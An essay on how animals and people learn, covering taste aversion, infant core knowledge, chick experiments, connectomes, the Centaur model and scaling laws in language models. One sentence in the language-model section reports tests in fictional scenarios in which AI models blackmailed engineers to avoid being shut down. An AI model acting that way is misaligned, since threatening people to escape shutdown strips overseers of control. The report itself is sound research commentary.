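Martin Seligman experienced this kind of learning in 1966, when he ate steak with sauce béarnaise and began to vomit about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him from then on. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Seligman (1980) remarks that he developed no aversion to the steak or the white plates, and that the sauce still tasted foul after he found out he had caught stomach flu. In the laboratory, by contrast, animals usually learned to link a signal with its consequence only when the two came close together in time, and they forgot the link when it no longer held.

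In a 1970 review, Seligman proposed that evolution has shaped each species to learn some associations easily, others with more effort, and some hardly at all. He hoped psychologists would start to map these differences species by species. They mostly went on studying what species have in common, and ten years later he called the article a failure, although other researchers had cited it over 300 times.

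If the only evidence that rats are prepared to link taste with illness is that they learn the link quickly, preparedness does not explain why they learn it quickly. Skinner had raised the same difficulty about nest-building. Damianopoulos (1989) makes this objection in *Biological constraints revisited*, and also warns against treating a failure to learn as evidence of a built-in limit. Rats had repeatedly failed to learn to press a lever to avoid a shock, and some psychologists concluded that rats are not built to learn this. But when another experimenter used intermittent shocks, a longer warning and a safety signal, the rats learned at a normal rate.

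The charge of circularity would fail if someone could use the way a species lives to predict what it will learn. Garcia and Koelling suggested that natural selection favoured linking taste with illness because an animal tastes whatever is about to enter its body. This explanation is sensible but applies to nearly every animal that eats. A more specific prediction might be that pigeons, which find food by sight, would link illness with colour. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, Garcia reports that pigeons made ill by blue water learned little about the colour, but learned well if the water was salty. Macphail complained in 1987 that nobody had convincingly connected such biases with how particular species live in the wild.

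### What the general laws absorbed

Defenders of general laws also responded by improving the laws. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, researchers eventually found many of the odd features of taste aversion in other kinds of conditioning, and began to explain them with "an expanding set of general learning principles". Some of these principles hold across many species. For example, people, pigeons, rats and rabbits all learn less about a signal when another one predicts the outcome better, and so do honeybees, whose brains evolved separately.

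Garcia found that rats came to dislike a sweet drink almost as strongly if they became ill half an hour later as if they became ill at once. One explanation is that delays normally prevent learning because other events in the meantime compete as possible causes. A rat may see and hear a great deal in half an hour, but if it links illness only to tastes, and has tasted nothing else, the sweet drink has no competitors. This explanation combines a general principle, competition between signals, with one built-in bias. But the bias can't be the whole explanation, since Domjan's one-day-old pups already had it and learned nothing when illness came 30 minutes after the taste. Learning over long delays appears later, at about the same age as other kinds of short-term memory.

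Other results are harder to explain by general principles of learning. When two signals come together, an animal usually learns about the stronger one and ignores the weaker. Garcia's group found the opposite with hawks, which learned about a weak signal, colour, only when it came with a strong one, taste. Hawks that became ill after eating a black mouse refused black and white mice alike, so they had not learned to use colour. If the black mouse also tasted unusual, they later backed away from black mice on sight and ate white ones eagerly.

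Even the textbook examples of general laws of learning may depend on what a species does naturally. In a 1940s experiment, cats could escape from a glass box by brushing against a pole, and one after another learned to rub it in the same stereotyped way. Psychologists explained this as learning from the reward of escape. More than thirty years later, Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box where rubbing had no effect, and the cats rubbed the pole anyway, much as pet cats rub against people's legs. Timberlake (2001) argues in *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning* that species-typical learning of this kind underlies the standard laboratory results in general. If so, Skinner's rats and pigeons fit his laws so well partly because experimenters had found tasks that suited them.

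Under the improved laws, unlike those Pavlov and Hull had hoped for, animals connect some signals with some consequences more easily than others, and researchers have to find out which. Garcia thought little of the theories available for this. To predict what an animal would do, he wrote, "I merely put myself in the animal's place."

### Are other animals equally clever?

Macphail accepted that species might have such biases but thought they mattered little. A catalogue of them would be "an addendum to the principal mechanisms of learning", which he took to be the same in all vertebrates. He had reviewed the research and found no convincing difference in intelligence, in kind or degree, between non-human vertebrates. He reasoned that causes precede their effects everywhere, so a mechanism for detecting causes would be useful to a goldfish and a monkey alike. He made an exception for humans,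 who in his view have the same general intelligence as other vertebrates plus an inborn device for acquiring language.

When a species fails a test, Macphail first asks whether the test suited it. Rats running for 256 food pellets slow down sharply when the reward drops to 16, and run more slowly than rats that never got more than 16, as if they were disappointed. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down, and the psychologist Jeff Bitterman concluded that fish do not form expectations. But he later showed that goldfish can learn that one stimulus goes with another, which is what an expectation requires. Rats do not always seem disappointed either. When a strong sugar solution is replaced with a weaker one, rats in a runway do not become slower than rats that only ever got the weaker one. Pigeons did much worse than rats in a maze where they had to avoid places they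 had already emptied, but after other researchers made small changes to the maze and the training, pigeons did as well as the rats had.

Roger Thomas replied in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* that Macphail had set an unfair standard, because he would accept a difference only after a species had failed repeatedly under varied conditions, and journals seldom publish failures. Bastos and Taylor (2020) offer more direct evidence in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*. Great apes, parrots and crows can work out where a reward is after someone hides it in a container, moves the container behind several screens and then shows that the container is empty. Lemurs and several other mammals fail this test, but they pass when they can see the reward move between the screens, so they evidently want it and can follow the procedure.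 Crows and jays that store food also remember places better than their non-storing relatives do, but they remember colours no better.

*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduces a collection of papers on the same question. Nearly all the contributors agreed with Macphail that intelligence does not differ in kind among vertebrates, but most thought that it differs in degree. Contributors Bastos and Taylor think that researchers have not properly tested for differences in kind, because they have mostly asked what is unique to humans.

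If Macphail was right that pigeons and rats are equally intelligent, that would support a general theory of learning, but it would not let us predict a pigeon's behavior from what we know about rats. His argument depends on attributing differences in performance to what each species perceives, what its body can do and what it is willing to work for. A psychologist who wanted a pigeon and a rat to behave alike would have to take all three into account, and much of what an animal will work for is built in.

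Adult animals are also a poor guide to what is built in. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) argues that some of an animal's quick, specialised skills develop automatically, while others are learned through general intelligence and practised until they become automatic. The two kinds look the same in an adult's behaviour, so much of the best evidence comes from the very young.

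### What infants expect

Elizabeth Spelke proposes, in *What Babies Know* (2022) and *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023), that human infants start with six systems of core knowledge, which deal with objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social partners. In her account, these systems work automatically and unconsciously, lie between perception and explicit belief, and are shared with other animals. Chollet took his four-part list of human priors from earlier versions of this theory.

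Infants cannot say what they expect, so experimenters measure how long they look. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends visible. When the experimenters took the block away, the infants looked longer at two short pieces of rod than at one long rod, presumably because they had expected a single object. In *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992), Wynn put a doll on a stage in front of five-month-olds, raised a screen to hide it, and placed a second doll behind it as they watched. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll than when it revealed two.

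A third experiment, reported by Gergely and colleagues (1995) in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, tested expectations about agents. Infants watched a circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight across, even though they had seen the jump before. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, infants also expect agents, like objects, to be solid.

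But most of these infants had been looking at the world for months. Slater and colleagues tried the rod experiment on newborns in 1990, and the newborns looked longer at the single long rod, as if they had seen two pieces. This suggests that infants may learn to see the rod as one object. However, when later experimenters changed how the rod moved, newborns responded as the older infants had.

The 25 commentaries on the précis criticise it from opposite sides. Spelke (2024) answers them in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution does not explain how it develops in a child. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, think that six innate systems are too few to explain where concepts come from.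 Duval, in *Is there only one innate modular system for spatial navigation?*, would add more systems just for navigation. So even people who agree that a lot is built in disagree about how many innate systems there are.

Researchers also disagree about how firmly this built-in knowledge is fixed. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that both children and adults set such principles aside after seeing a small amount of evidence against them on a screen. This may be weak evidence against Spelke's view, because people know that anything can happen in a cartoon, and their beliefs about a cartoon could change while the unconscious system stays the same.

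### What a network learns from a child's view

Another way to test whether children need built-in knowledge is to train a model that has very little of it on a child's experience. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. They trained one network to encode the images and another to encode what people said, so that a frame and an utterance that occurred together got similar codes, while mismatched ones got different codes.

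The researchers built in the architecture and this objective, but nothing specifically about balls or cots. They tested the system with a word and four frames from the same child's video, only one of which showed the thing named. It chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It scored only about 35 per cent with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, which were unlike anything in its training. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, got similar results with recordings from three children, and found that what a network learned varied with the child whose recordings it was trained on.

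This is good evidence that a child could learn some words for visible things without any inborn knowledge of language. But the researchers gave the network written transcripts, so it did not have to pick words out of a stream of sound, as the child did. The child also controlled where the camera pointed. If built-in interests make infants turn towards faces and moving objects, those interests helped determine what the network saw.

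A test in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido and colleagues, 2025) resembles an infant's surprise at a disappearing doll more closely than choosing pictures for words does. The researchers hid parts of ordinary videos and trained a network to predict what was missing in terms of a summary of the scene that it had learned itself, rather than the exact colour of each pixel. They then showed it pairs of films, one possible and one impossible, and counted it right if its prediction error was larger for the impossible one. It was right 98 per cent of the time on one standard set of films. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance, so the result depended heavily on what the network was trained to predict.

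A version of the network trained on only a week of video still beat chance. If Wynn's five-month-olds had been awake for ten hours a day, they had already had about 1,500 hours to learn from, roughly nine times as much. They could therefore have learned to expect hidden objects to continue existing. This result does not show that they did, because the network learned from recorded films, while infants start out in a cot with blurred eyesight.

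### Newborn chicks in artificial worlds

To separate what an animal could learn from what it does learn, experimenters need to control everything it sees from birth. They can do this with chicks but not with infants. Bastos and Taylor list several things chicks can do without relevant experience, such as recognising a partly hidden object and going round a barrier to reach something they want. Ducklings that imprint on two identical objects later prefer to follow a new pair of identical objects over a mismatched pair.

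Justin Wood and his colleagues hatch chicks in darkness and raise them in chambers where screens display a single virtual object. The chicks imprint on it and try to stay close. In one experiment, the object turned through only a narrow range of angles for the first week. In the second week, the researchers showed it from new angles beside an unfamiliar object and measured which of the two each chick spent more time with. Most chicks recognised the object they had grown up with.

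Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) gave artificial networks the same task in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated chick around in it and trained the networks on what it would have seen. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects. They were trained to give similar codes to images that came close together in time, in effect assuming that what you see now is probably what you saw a moment ago. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles, so a general learning rule with one broad assumption seems to be enough for this ability. Real chicks may use a similar assumption, since they don't develop the ability if the object they grow up with changes abruptly instead of turning smoothly.

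The chicks and the networks had the same visual input, but the researchers could not score them the same way. A chick shows which object it recognises by walking over to it. The networks had no drive to approach anything, so the researchers used labelled images to train a simple classifier to identify the object from the networks' codes. The comparison therefore covers how chicks and networks learn to see, but not the chick's built-in drive to stay near whatever it saw first.

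Another of the group's experiments, which Spelke co-authored, supports her view. In *Object Permanence in Newborn Chicks Is Robust Against Opposing Evidence*, Wood and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where an object that went out of view always reappeared somewhere it could not have reached. The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw a hidden object behave normally. When the researchers tested where the chicks would look for a hidden object, the chicks behaved just like those raised in a world with ordinary objects. A learner that relied on its experience would have come to expect objects to reappear in impossible places. Evidently, the chicks had not learned object permanence from experience, and contrary experience did not make them give it up.

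Infants may differ from chicks, because a chick has to walk and feed itself almost at once, while an infant has months to learn. But the result in chicks shows that object permanence can be built in even though a general learner could acquire it. So when a network learns something from experience, we can conclude only that a child doesn't need to be born knowing it.

### How small a built-in bias can be

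The rats' bias could consist of a few numbers in an otherwise general learner, although it looks like a special mechanism for avoiding poison. Suppose a rat uses Bayes' rule to decide whether a new taste or light causes illness. It starts with a probability of 0.2 for the taste and 0.002 for the light. The rat will be ill 90 per cent of the time after meeting something that causes illness, and 5 per cent of the time after meeting something that doesn't.

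| Times the rat has been ill afterwards | Probability that the taste is to blame | Probability that the light is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.92 |

After one illness, this rat avoids the taste and ignores the light, as Miller and Domjan's rats did. It would eventually learn about the light too, which fits Seligman's idea that preparedness is a matter of degree. Two more numbers, favoring the light over the taste, would make the rat link shock more readily with the light. All four numbers might come from a single assumption, that trouble inside the body comes from something swallowed and trouble on the skin comes from something outside. Domjan's results with pups suggest an assumption about this broad, because the pups linked shock with the feel of a floor before they could see a light.

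Selective learning therefore shows that animals don't start out ready to connect anything with anything. This is consistent with Goyal and Bengio's view, since their few principles already included broad assumptions about the world. It also doesn't show that the built-in part of a mind is large. Spelke, too, lists only six systems, though each may contain a good deal of knowledge.

The pigs and raccoons give more support to the view that we need to know what a particular kind of animal wants and tends to do. A trainer could not infer a pig's rooting from any broad assumption about causes and would have to learn about it separately. Byrnes would roughly expect this, since he thinks that inborn drives and reflexes differ between species while learning is much the same. The chicks are harder for him to explain. Their belief in hidden objects is not a drive, and they did not learn it from what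 they saw. He could attribute it to a crude brainstem circuit, like the one that makes mice run from a diving bird, but that circuit responds to a visible shape, and the chicks were looking for a hidden object.

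## Is a complete description of a mind an understanding of it?

A complete map of a newborn chick's brain might show whether its belief that hidden objects still exist depends on a crude circuit in the brainstem. Neuroscientists already have such maps for a few small animals, and many hope that enough of this data will lead to an understanding of larger animals. A complete description could list every neuron and connection, record everything the neurons do, or state what the animal would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who knew everything a person would do still could not tell what the person wanted.

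Popov (2023) proposes another kind of completeness. He argues that psychologists should accept a theory of memory only if it precisely predicts what each person will do in any new memory task, after at most a standard set of tests on that person. Such a theory would be extremely useful, but a system that made the right predictions without revealing how it made them would also meet this standard.

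### What philosophers mean by scientific understanding

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks deny that a perfect oracle would count as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how its predictions came about. De Regt calls a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. The expected-loss rule is intelligible in this sense, because anyone who has learned it can see without calculating that a slow animal should run from less alarming sounds than a fast one. Intelligibility alone can't be enough for understanding, since astrologers can also recognise the consequences of astrology.

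In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) applies de Regt's test to devices that read signals from the brain's motor cortex and use them to move a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used a simple method that gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds up these directions, weighting each by how fast its neuron fires. If the neurons that prefer "up" and the neurons that prefer "right" fire equally, the arm should move diagonally. Researchers no longer believe the method's assumptions, including that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Artificial neural networks now predict neurons' activity far more accurately, but they do much worse on de Regt's test. Chirimuuta concludes that neuroscientists increasingly have to choose between accuracy and understanding.

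Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that scientists often gain understanding from idealisations, which are strictly false. If they are right, replacing a simple falsehood with all the true details can leave people understanding less. This helps the case for priors and goals, because the expected-loss rule may be an idealisation. An animal that never calculates a probability might still behave much as the rule predicts. But a false assumption is only useful where the error does little harm. The simple method's assumption that directions are evenly spread distorted the results when researchers reconstructed movements from old recordings, but when someone was using the device, their brain compensated for the error.

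Michael Strevens holds that a good explanation leaves out whatever made no difference to the event. Given its stakes, the vulnerable animal in the grass would have run from the rustle with any prior probability of a predator above 1 in 73, so an explanation needs to include only the fact that its prior was above that. A list of every atom in the animal would include whatever made it run, but also a vast number of facts that made no difference, and it wouldn't show which were which.

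### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying a system at three levels. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) uses these levels to describe what a full understanding of the brain would include.

| Level | Question | Possible answer for the animal in the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem is the system solving? | Whether to run, given how common predators are and what it would lose in an attack |
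| Algorithmic | What steps does it take? | It compares each sound with a threshold |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Neurons that connect its ears to its leg muscles |

Theorists state priors and goals at the computational level. If an animal also stores its prior and its stakes separately, a biologist who examined its brain closely enough could find both. But if it stores only a threshold, neither number is in its brain, and the biologist would have to look outside the brain, at how evolution or experience set the threshold. A description of the brain alone could then be complete at the lower two levels without containing a prior or a goal.

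### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods would lead to an understanding of a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and written a simulation of it. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, which is better data than any neuroscientist has about an animal.

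Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, decodes it, sends the numbers to a circuit that adds them, and stores the result. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether they could learn how the chip works by treating it as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

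| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to one more than the total.)

Transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it happens to need a damaged operation while starting up, so it would be wrong to call any of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Donkey Kong differs from Space Invaders because of the program in its cartridge, not because of anything in the chip. The experiment also shows a problem with using Strevens's idea in the laboratory, since each of those 186 transistors made a difference to one game, but a list of them does not explain how the chip runs that game.

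The other methods also found patterns that revealed little. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, as some neurons in the visual system do, but these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness. Regions of the chip had their own rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Those signals are real and important, but finding them does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

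Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a chip in many ways. They simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and experiments that made the chip repeat a single operation would probably have revealed more. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains, which have more kinds of parts and are harder to record from. They say they could have searched for circuits that add if they had known the chip contained some. So even with nearly unlimited data, they needed an idea of what the parts were for.

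### What wiring diagrams can predict

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about a decade of tracing neurons by hand on microscope images, and later researchers filled some gaps, particularly in the nerve cord. Biologists still don't understand this nervous system, which suggests that a complete list of connections isn't enough to understand one.

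According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, certain features of the worm's wiring reliably predict how its neurons work together, especially in the circuits for crawling. But the same paper calls the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* presents a model that reproduces the activity of the neurons that mostly determine how the worm moves, but acknowledges that scientists know relatively little about how the neurons between its senses and its muscles make decisions together.

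Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the worm's wiring diagram by switching on neurons one at a time with light in 113 worms and recording how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. They then used a standard simulation to predict the responses from the wiring. Pairs predicted to have large responses did tend to have larger ones, but overall the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

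Even when Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength of every connection to fit their measurements, the match was poor. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a connection. In mutant worms that mostly lack this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted the measurements somewhat better, but still not well. The researchers had immobilised the worms, and the simulation depends on assumptions about how neurons behave, so either may explain some of the mismatch. However, the chemical signals are real, and the wiring diagram doesn't show them.

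The diagram also cannot show what a particular worm has learned. *C. elegans* can remember things for up to a day, and *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that some worms roam more than others. To predict how far a worm will roam, a biologist would need to know about that worm as well as the species.

Biologists have done better with the fruit fly, although it has 400 times as many neurons as the worm and 7,000 times as many connections. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review of research on such diagrams, describes several cases in which researchers worked out what a circuit does from its wiring and later confirmed it by experiment. In one, two kinds of cell each receive input from one visual pathway and inhibit another, like a toggle switch. The diagram also showed that this switch is connected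 to neurons involved in aggression, so researchers predicted that aggression would change how a fly responds to objects the size of another fly. Experiments supported this. The wiring helped them find how an internal state, something close to a goal, affects how a fly responds to what it sees.

A wiring diagram becomes still more useful when researchers add a goal to it. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the same wiring as the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They couldn't tell from the wiring how each neuron behaves, so they estimated the missing numbers by training the network to detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with many earlier experiments on real flies. This worked because biologists already had a good idea of what that part of the brain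 does.

Vision is also a favourable case because the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit many times. For the brain as a whole, Kyllmann and Keesey consider a wiring diagram necessary but not sufficient. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) explain in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the diagram shows which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models of the fly's brain have predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming work. The report also scores simulations of various animals on ten measures, and none does well on all of them.

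### Centaur

Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments, predicts behaviour well but was never meant to describe the brain, which makes it nearly the reverse of a wiring diagram. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compared it with Llama, the language model it was built from, and with models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person made. The averages below are geometric means calculated from the published scores.

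| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| A gambling task with a third option added | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 0.19 | 0.15 | none available |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. The margin is modest for people it wasn't trained on, but doing this with one model across so many tasks is impressive.

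Critics have tested whether Centaur understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four tasks on which it had done especially well and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what people saw and chose. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did, even when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. On two of the four tasks, it also outperformed those models when everything except the choices was removed.

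Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice. The test with the false order is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because Centaur was meant to predict people who had never received that order and whose recorded choices were other letters. The test without instructions is more revealing. The instructions contain people's goal, such as learning which trees grow best in which garden, so Centaur could predict people fairly well without being given their goal. Its predictions were better with the instructions, so it was making some use of them.

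A model can also predict a person's next choice well yet be unable to behave like a person. Suppose a woman chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 turns, and the right one for the next 50. She plays the left machine for 55 turns, notices the change and plays the right one for the other 45. A rule that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if we use the same rule to play the game, starting on the left, it will choose the left machine on all 100 turns.

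Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, gave Centaur a task like this and let it respond to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. It adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more mistakes than people do.

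Binz and colleagues had already run such simulations. In a gambling task where people can explore before settling on an option, Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored similarly. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. The two teams measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur was much worse at predicting an artificial player than at predicting people, and took this as evidence that it had learned something specifically human.

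Jeffrey Bowers, who had earlier criticised Bayesian models as just-so stories, called Centaur "absurd". *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that Bowers and his colleagues got it to recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and to give reaction times of one millisecond. A psychologist who knew even a little about human memory would not have predicted 256 digits. Bowers's main complaint is that Centaur explains nothing. An analogue clock and a digital clock can show the same time but work differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's answers is not evidence of matching their thought processes, unless Centaur's supporters can defend the assumption that only the answers matter.

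Binz largely accepts this point. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He and his colleagues see it as a tool for finding one, and their paper includes an example. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three strategies psychologists had considered, but much less well than Centaur did.

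The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the tie-breaking model had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-breaking rule with a blend of the two strategies, and the blend matched Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, the tie-breaking model scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the blend 71.7. The blend covers only one task, but it passes de Regt's test. Anyone who reads it can guess, without a computer, that a product with two good ratings from weak experts may lose to one that only the best expert likes.

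### A listing and a theory people can use

Suppose a biologist records how an island lizard responds to 50 sounds, at 20 levels of hunger and in 10 places, producing a table of 10,000 correct entries. The table shows that the lizard ignores rustles. Someone who knows that the lizard's prior for a predator is very low can see why, and can expect it to start running from rustles once it has learned that cats have reached the island. A complete enough table would also include what the lizard does after the cats arrive, but nothing in the table would connect those entries to the earlier ones.

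The second person knows a prior and a goal, organised by a rule, and the rule is essential. Someone given 30 gigabytes of another person's beliefs and wishes, in no particular order, would be hardly better off than Jonas and Kording were with their transistors. They would need to know which beliefs bear on which choices, and they could use a principle such as the expected-loss rule to work that out. We therefore can't predict what the lizard will do from a list of priors and goals alone, or from a rule alone.

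A full description is still worth having. Without the worm's wiring diagram, Randi and colleagues would not have known that something besides the wiring was carrying signals. Researchers found the fly's toggle switch by studying its wiring. A theory about priors and goals can be easy to understand but wrong, as when someone assumes that a slow animal is nervous, and people use detailed records to find such mistakes.

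### Whether minds are too complicated for people

All this assumes that there is a theory people can use. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that there is any short description of what a brain has learned. Jonas and Kording argue that scientists can eventually work out how the brain works by guessing and testing if it is simple, but may never get it right if it isn't.

According to *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (Sripada, 2026), the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought science could explain fairly self-contained processes such as vision, but probably not general reasoning, because what a person thinks next may depend on anything they already know. A man who hears a noise downstairs may think of the cat, a burglar or the window he left open, depending on what he remembers. If any belief may matter, an explanation of reasoning can't safely leave any out, and the short explanations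 that Strevens recommends may not exist. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly suspected that science might never explain how people keep finding new and suitable things to say.

Sripada thinks language models have weakened this case, because they can reason about almost any subject and hold open-ended conversations. Researchers can inspect, damage and retrain these systems, which they cannot do with people. Sripada admits that building something is not the same as understanding it, and the microprocessor shows that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it either. People do understand the microprocessor, because its designers built it from parts with separate jobs, but a mind that nobody designed may not divide up that way.

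People could understand particular choices even if nobody ever has a complete theory of how a person reasons, and Fodor may well be right that nobody will. Any belief might affect a choice, but usually very few do. In Dennett's story about the telephone call, the human who expected a car, two people and a bottle of wine ignored almost everything the husband knew. If the husband had remembered a case of wine in the garage, the prediction could have failed, but that one fact would have been enough to explain why.

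## Language models: minds whose recipe is known

A developer who trains a language model knows far more about it than any biologist knows about an animal. They chose its training recipe, can look up the documents it learned from and can read every number inside it. If a few general principles are enough to understand a mind, a language model should be the easiest one to understand. But in late 2025, the researchers behind Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, who study the company's Claude models, still wrote that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

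We can ask about a language model's goals and assumptions without settling the disputed question of whether it has a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. In this modest sense, a language model can have goals and a model of the world even if it has no experiences.

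Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a vast amount of text to predict each *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss for a token is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In post-training, the developers adjust the network so that it replies as they prefer when acting as an assistant.

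These objectives are exact, but they reveal little about what the finished model will aim at. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier tests, set in fictional scenarios, in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nobody could have inferred this behavior from the objective of predicting the next token.

### A physics of learning

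In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for general principles. They argue that nothing about how a network is trained is hidden, so the only obstacle to a theory is that the ingredients of training interact in complicated ways. They think a theory is now emerging, and they offer five lines of evidence.

Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly, including the kind in which Saxe and colleagues found that broad distinctions emerge before fine ones. Other researchers study what happens when a network is infinitely wide, much as physicists derive the gas laws by imagining infinitely many particles. They found that very wide networks learn in one of two ways, depending on how engineers scale the output. In "lazy" training the network's internal representations hardly change, while in "rich" training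 its neurons specialise in different features of the data.

Theorists have also begun to explain the settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. With the right scaling, an engineer can find the best learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one. Different networks also often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models, although this result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

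The remaining line of evidence consists of simple laws, of which the best known are *scaling laws*. If N is the number of adjustable numbers in a network, and neither data nor computing power is in short supply, the loss is roughly

L = A × N^(−α)

where A and α are constants for a given family of networks. Suppose that a developer trains the three smallest models in the table below and finds that every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.8. That makes α about 0.097, and the developer can predict the last two losses before paying to train the models. (The figures are only an illustration.)

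| Adjustable numbers | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 (measured) | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 3.20 (measured) | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 2.56 (measured) | 0.08 |
| 10 billion | 2.05 (predicted) | 0.13 |
| 100 billion | 1.64 (predicted) | 0.19 |

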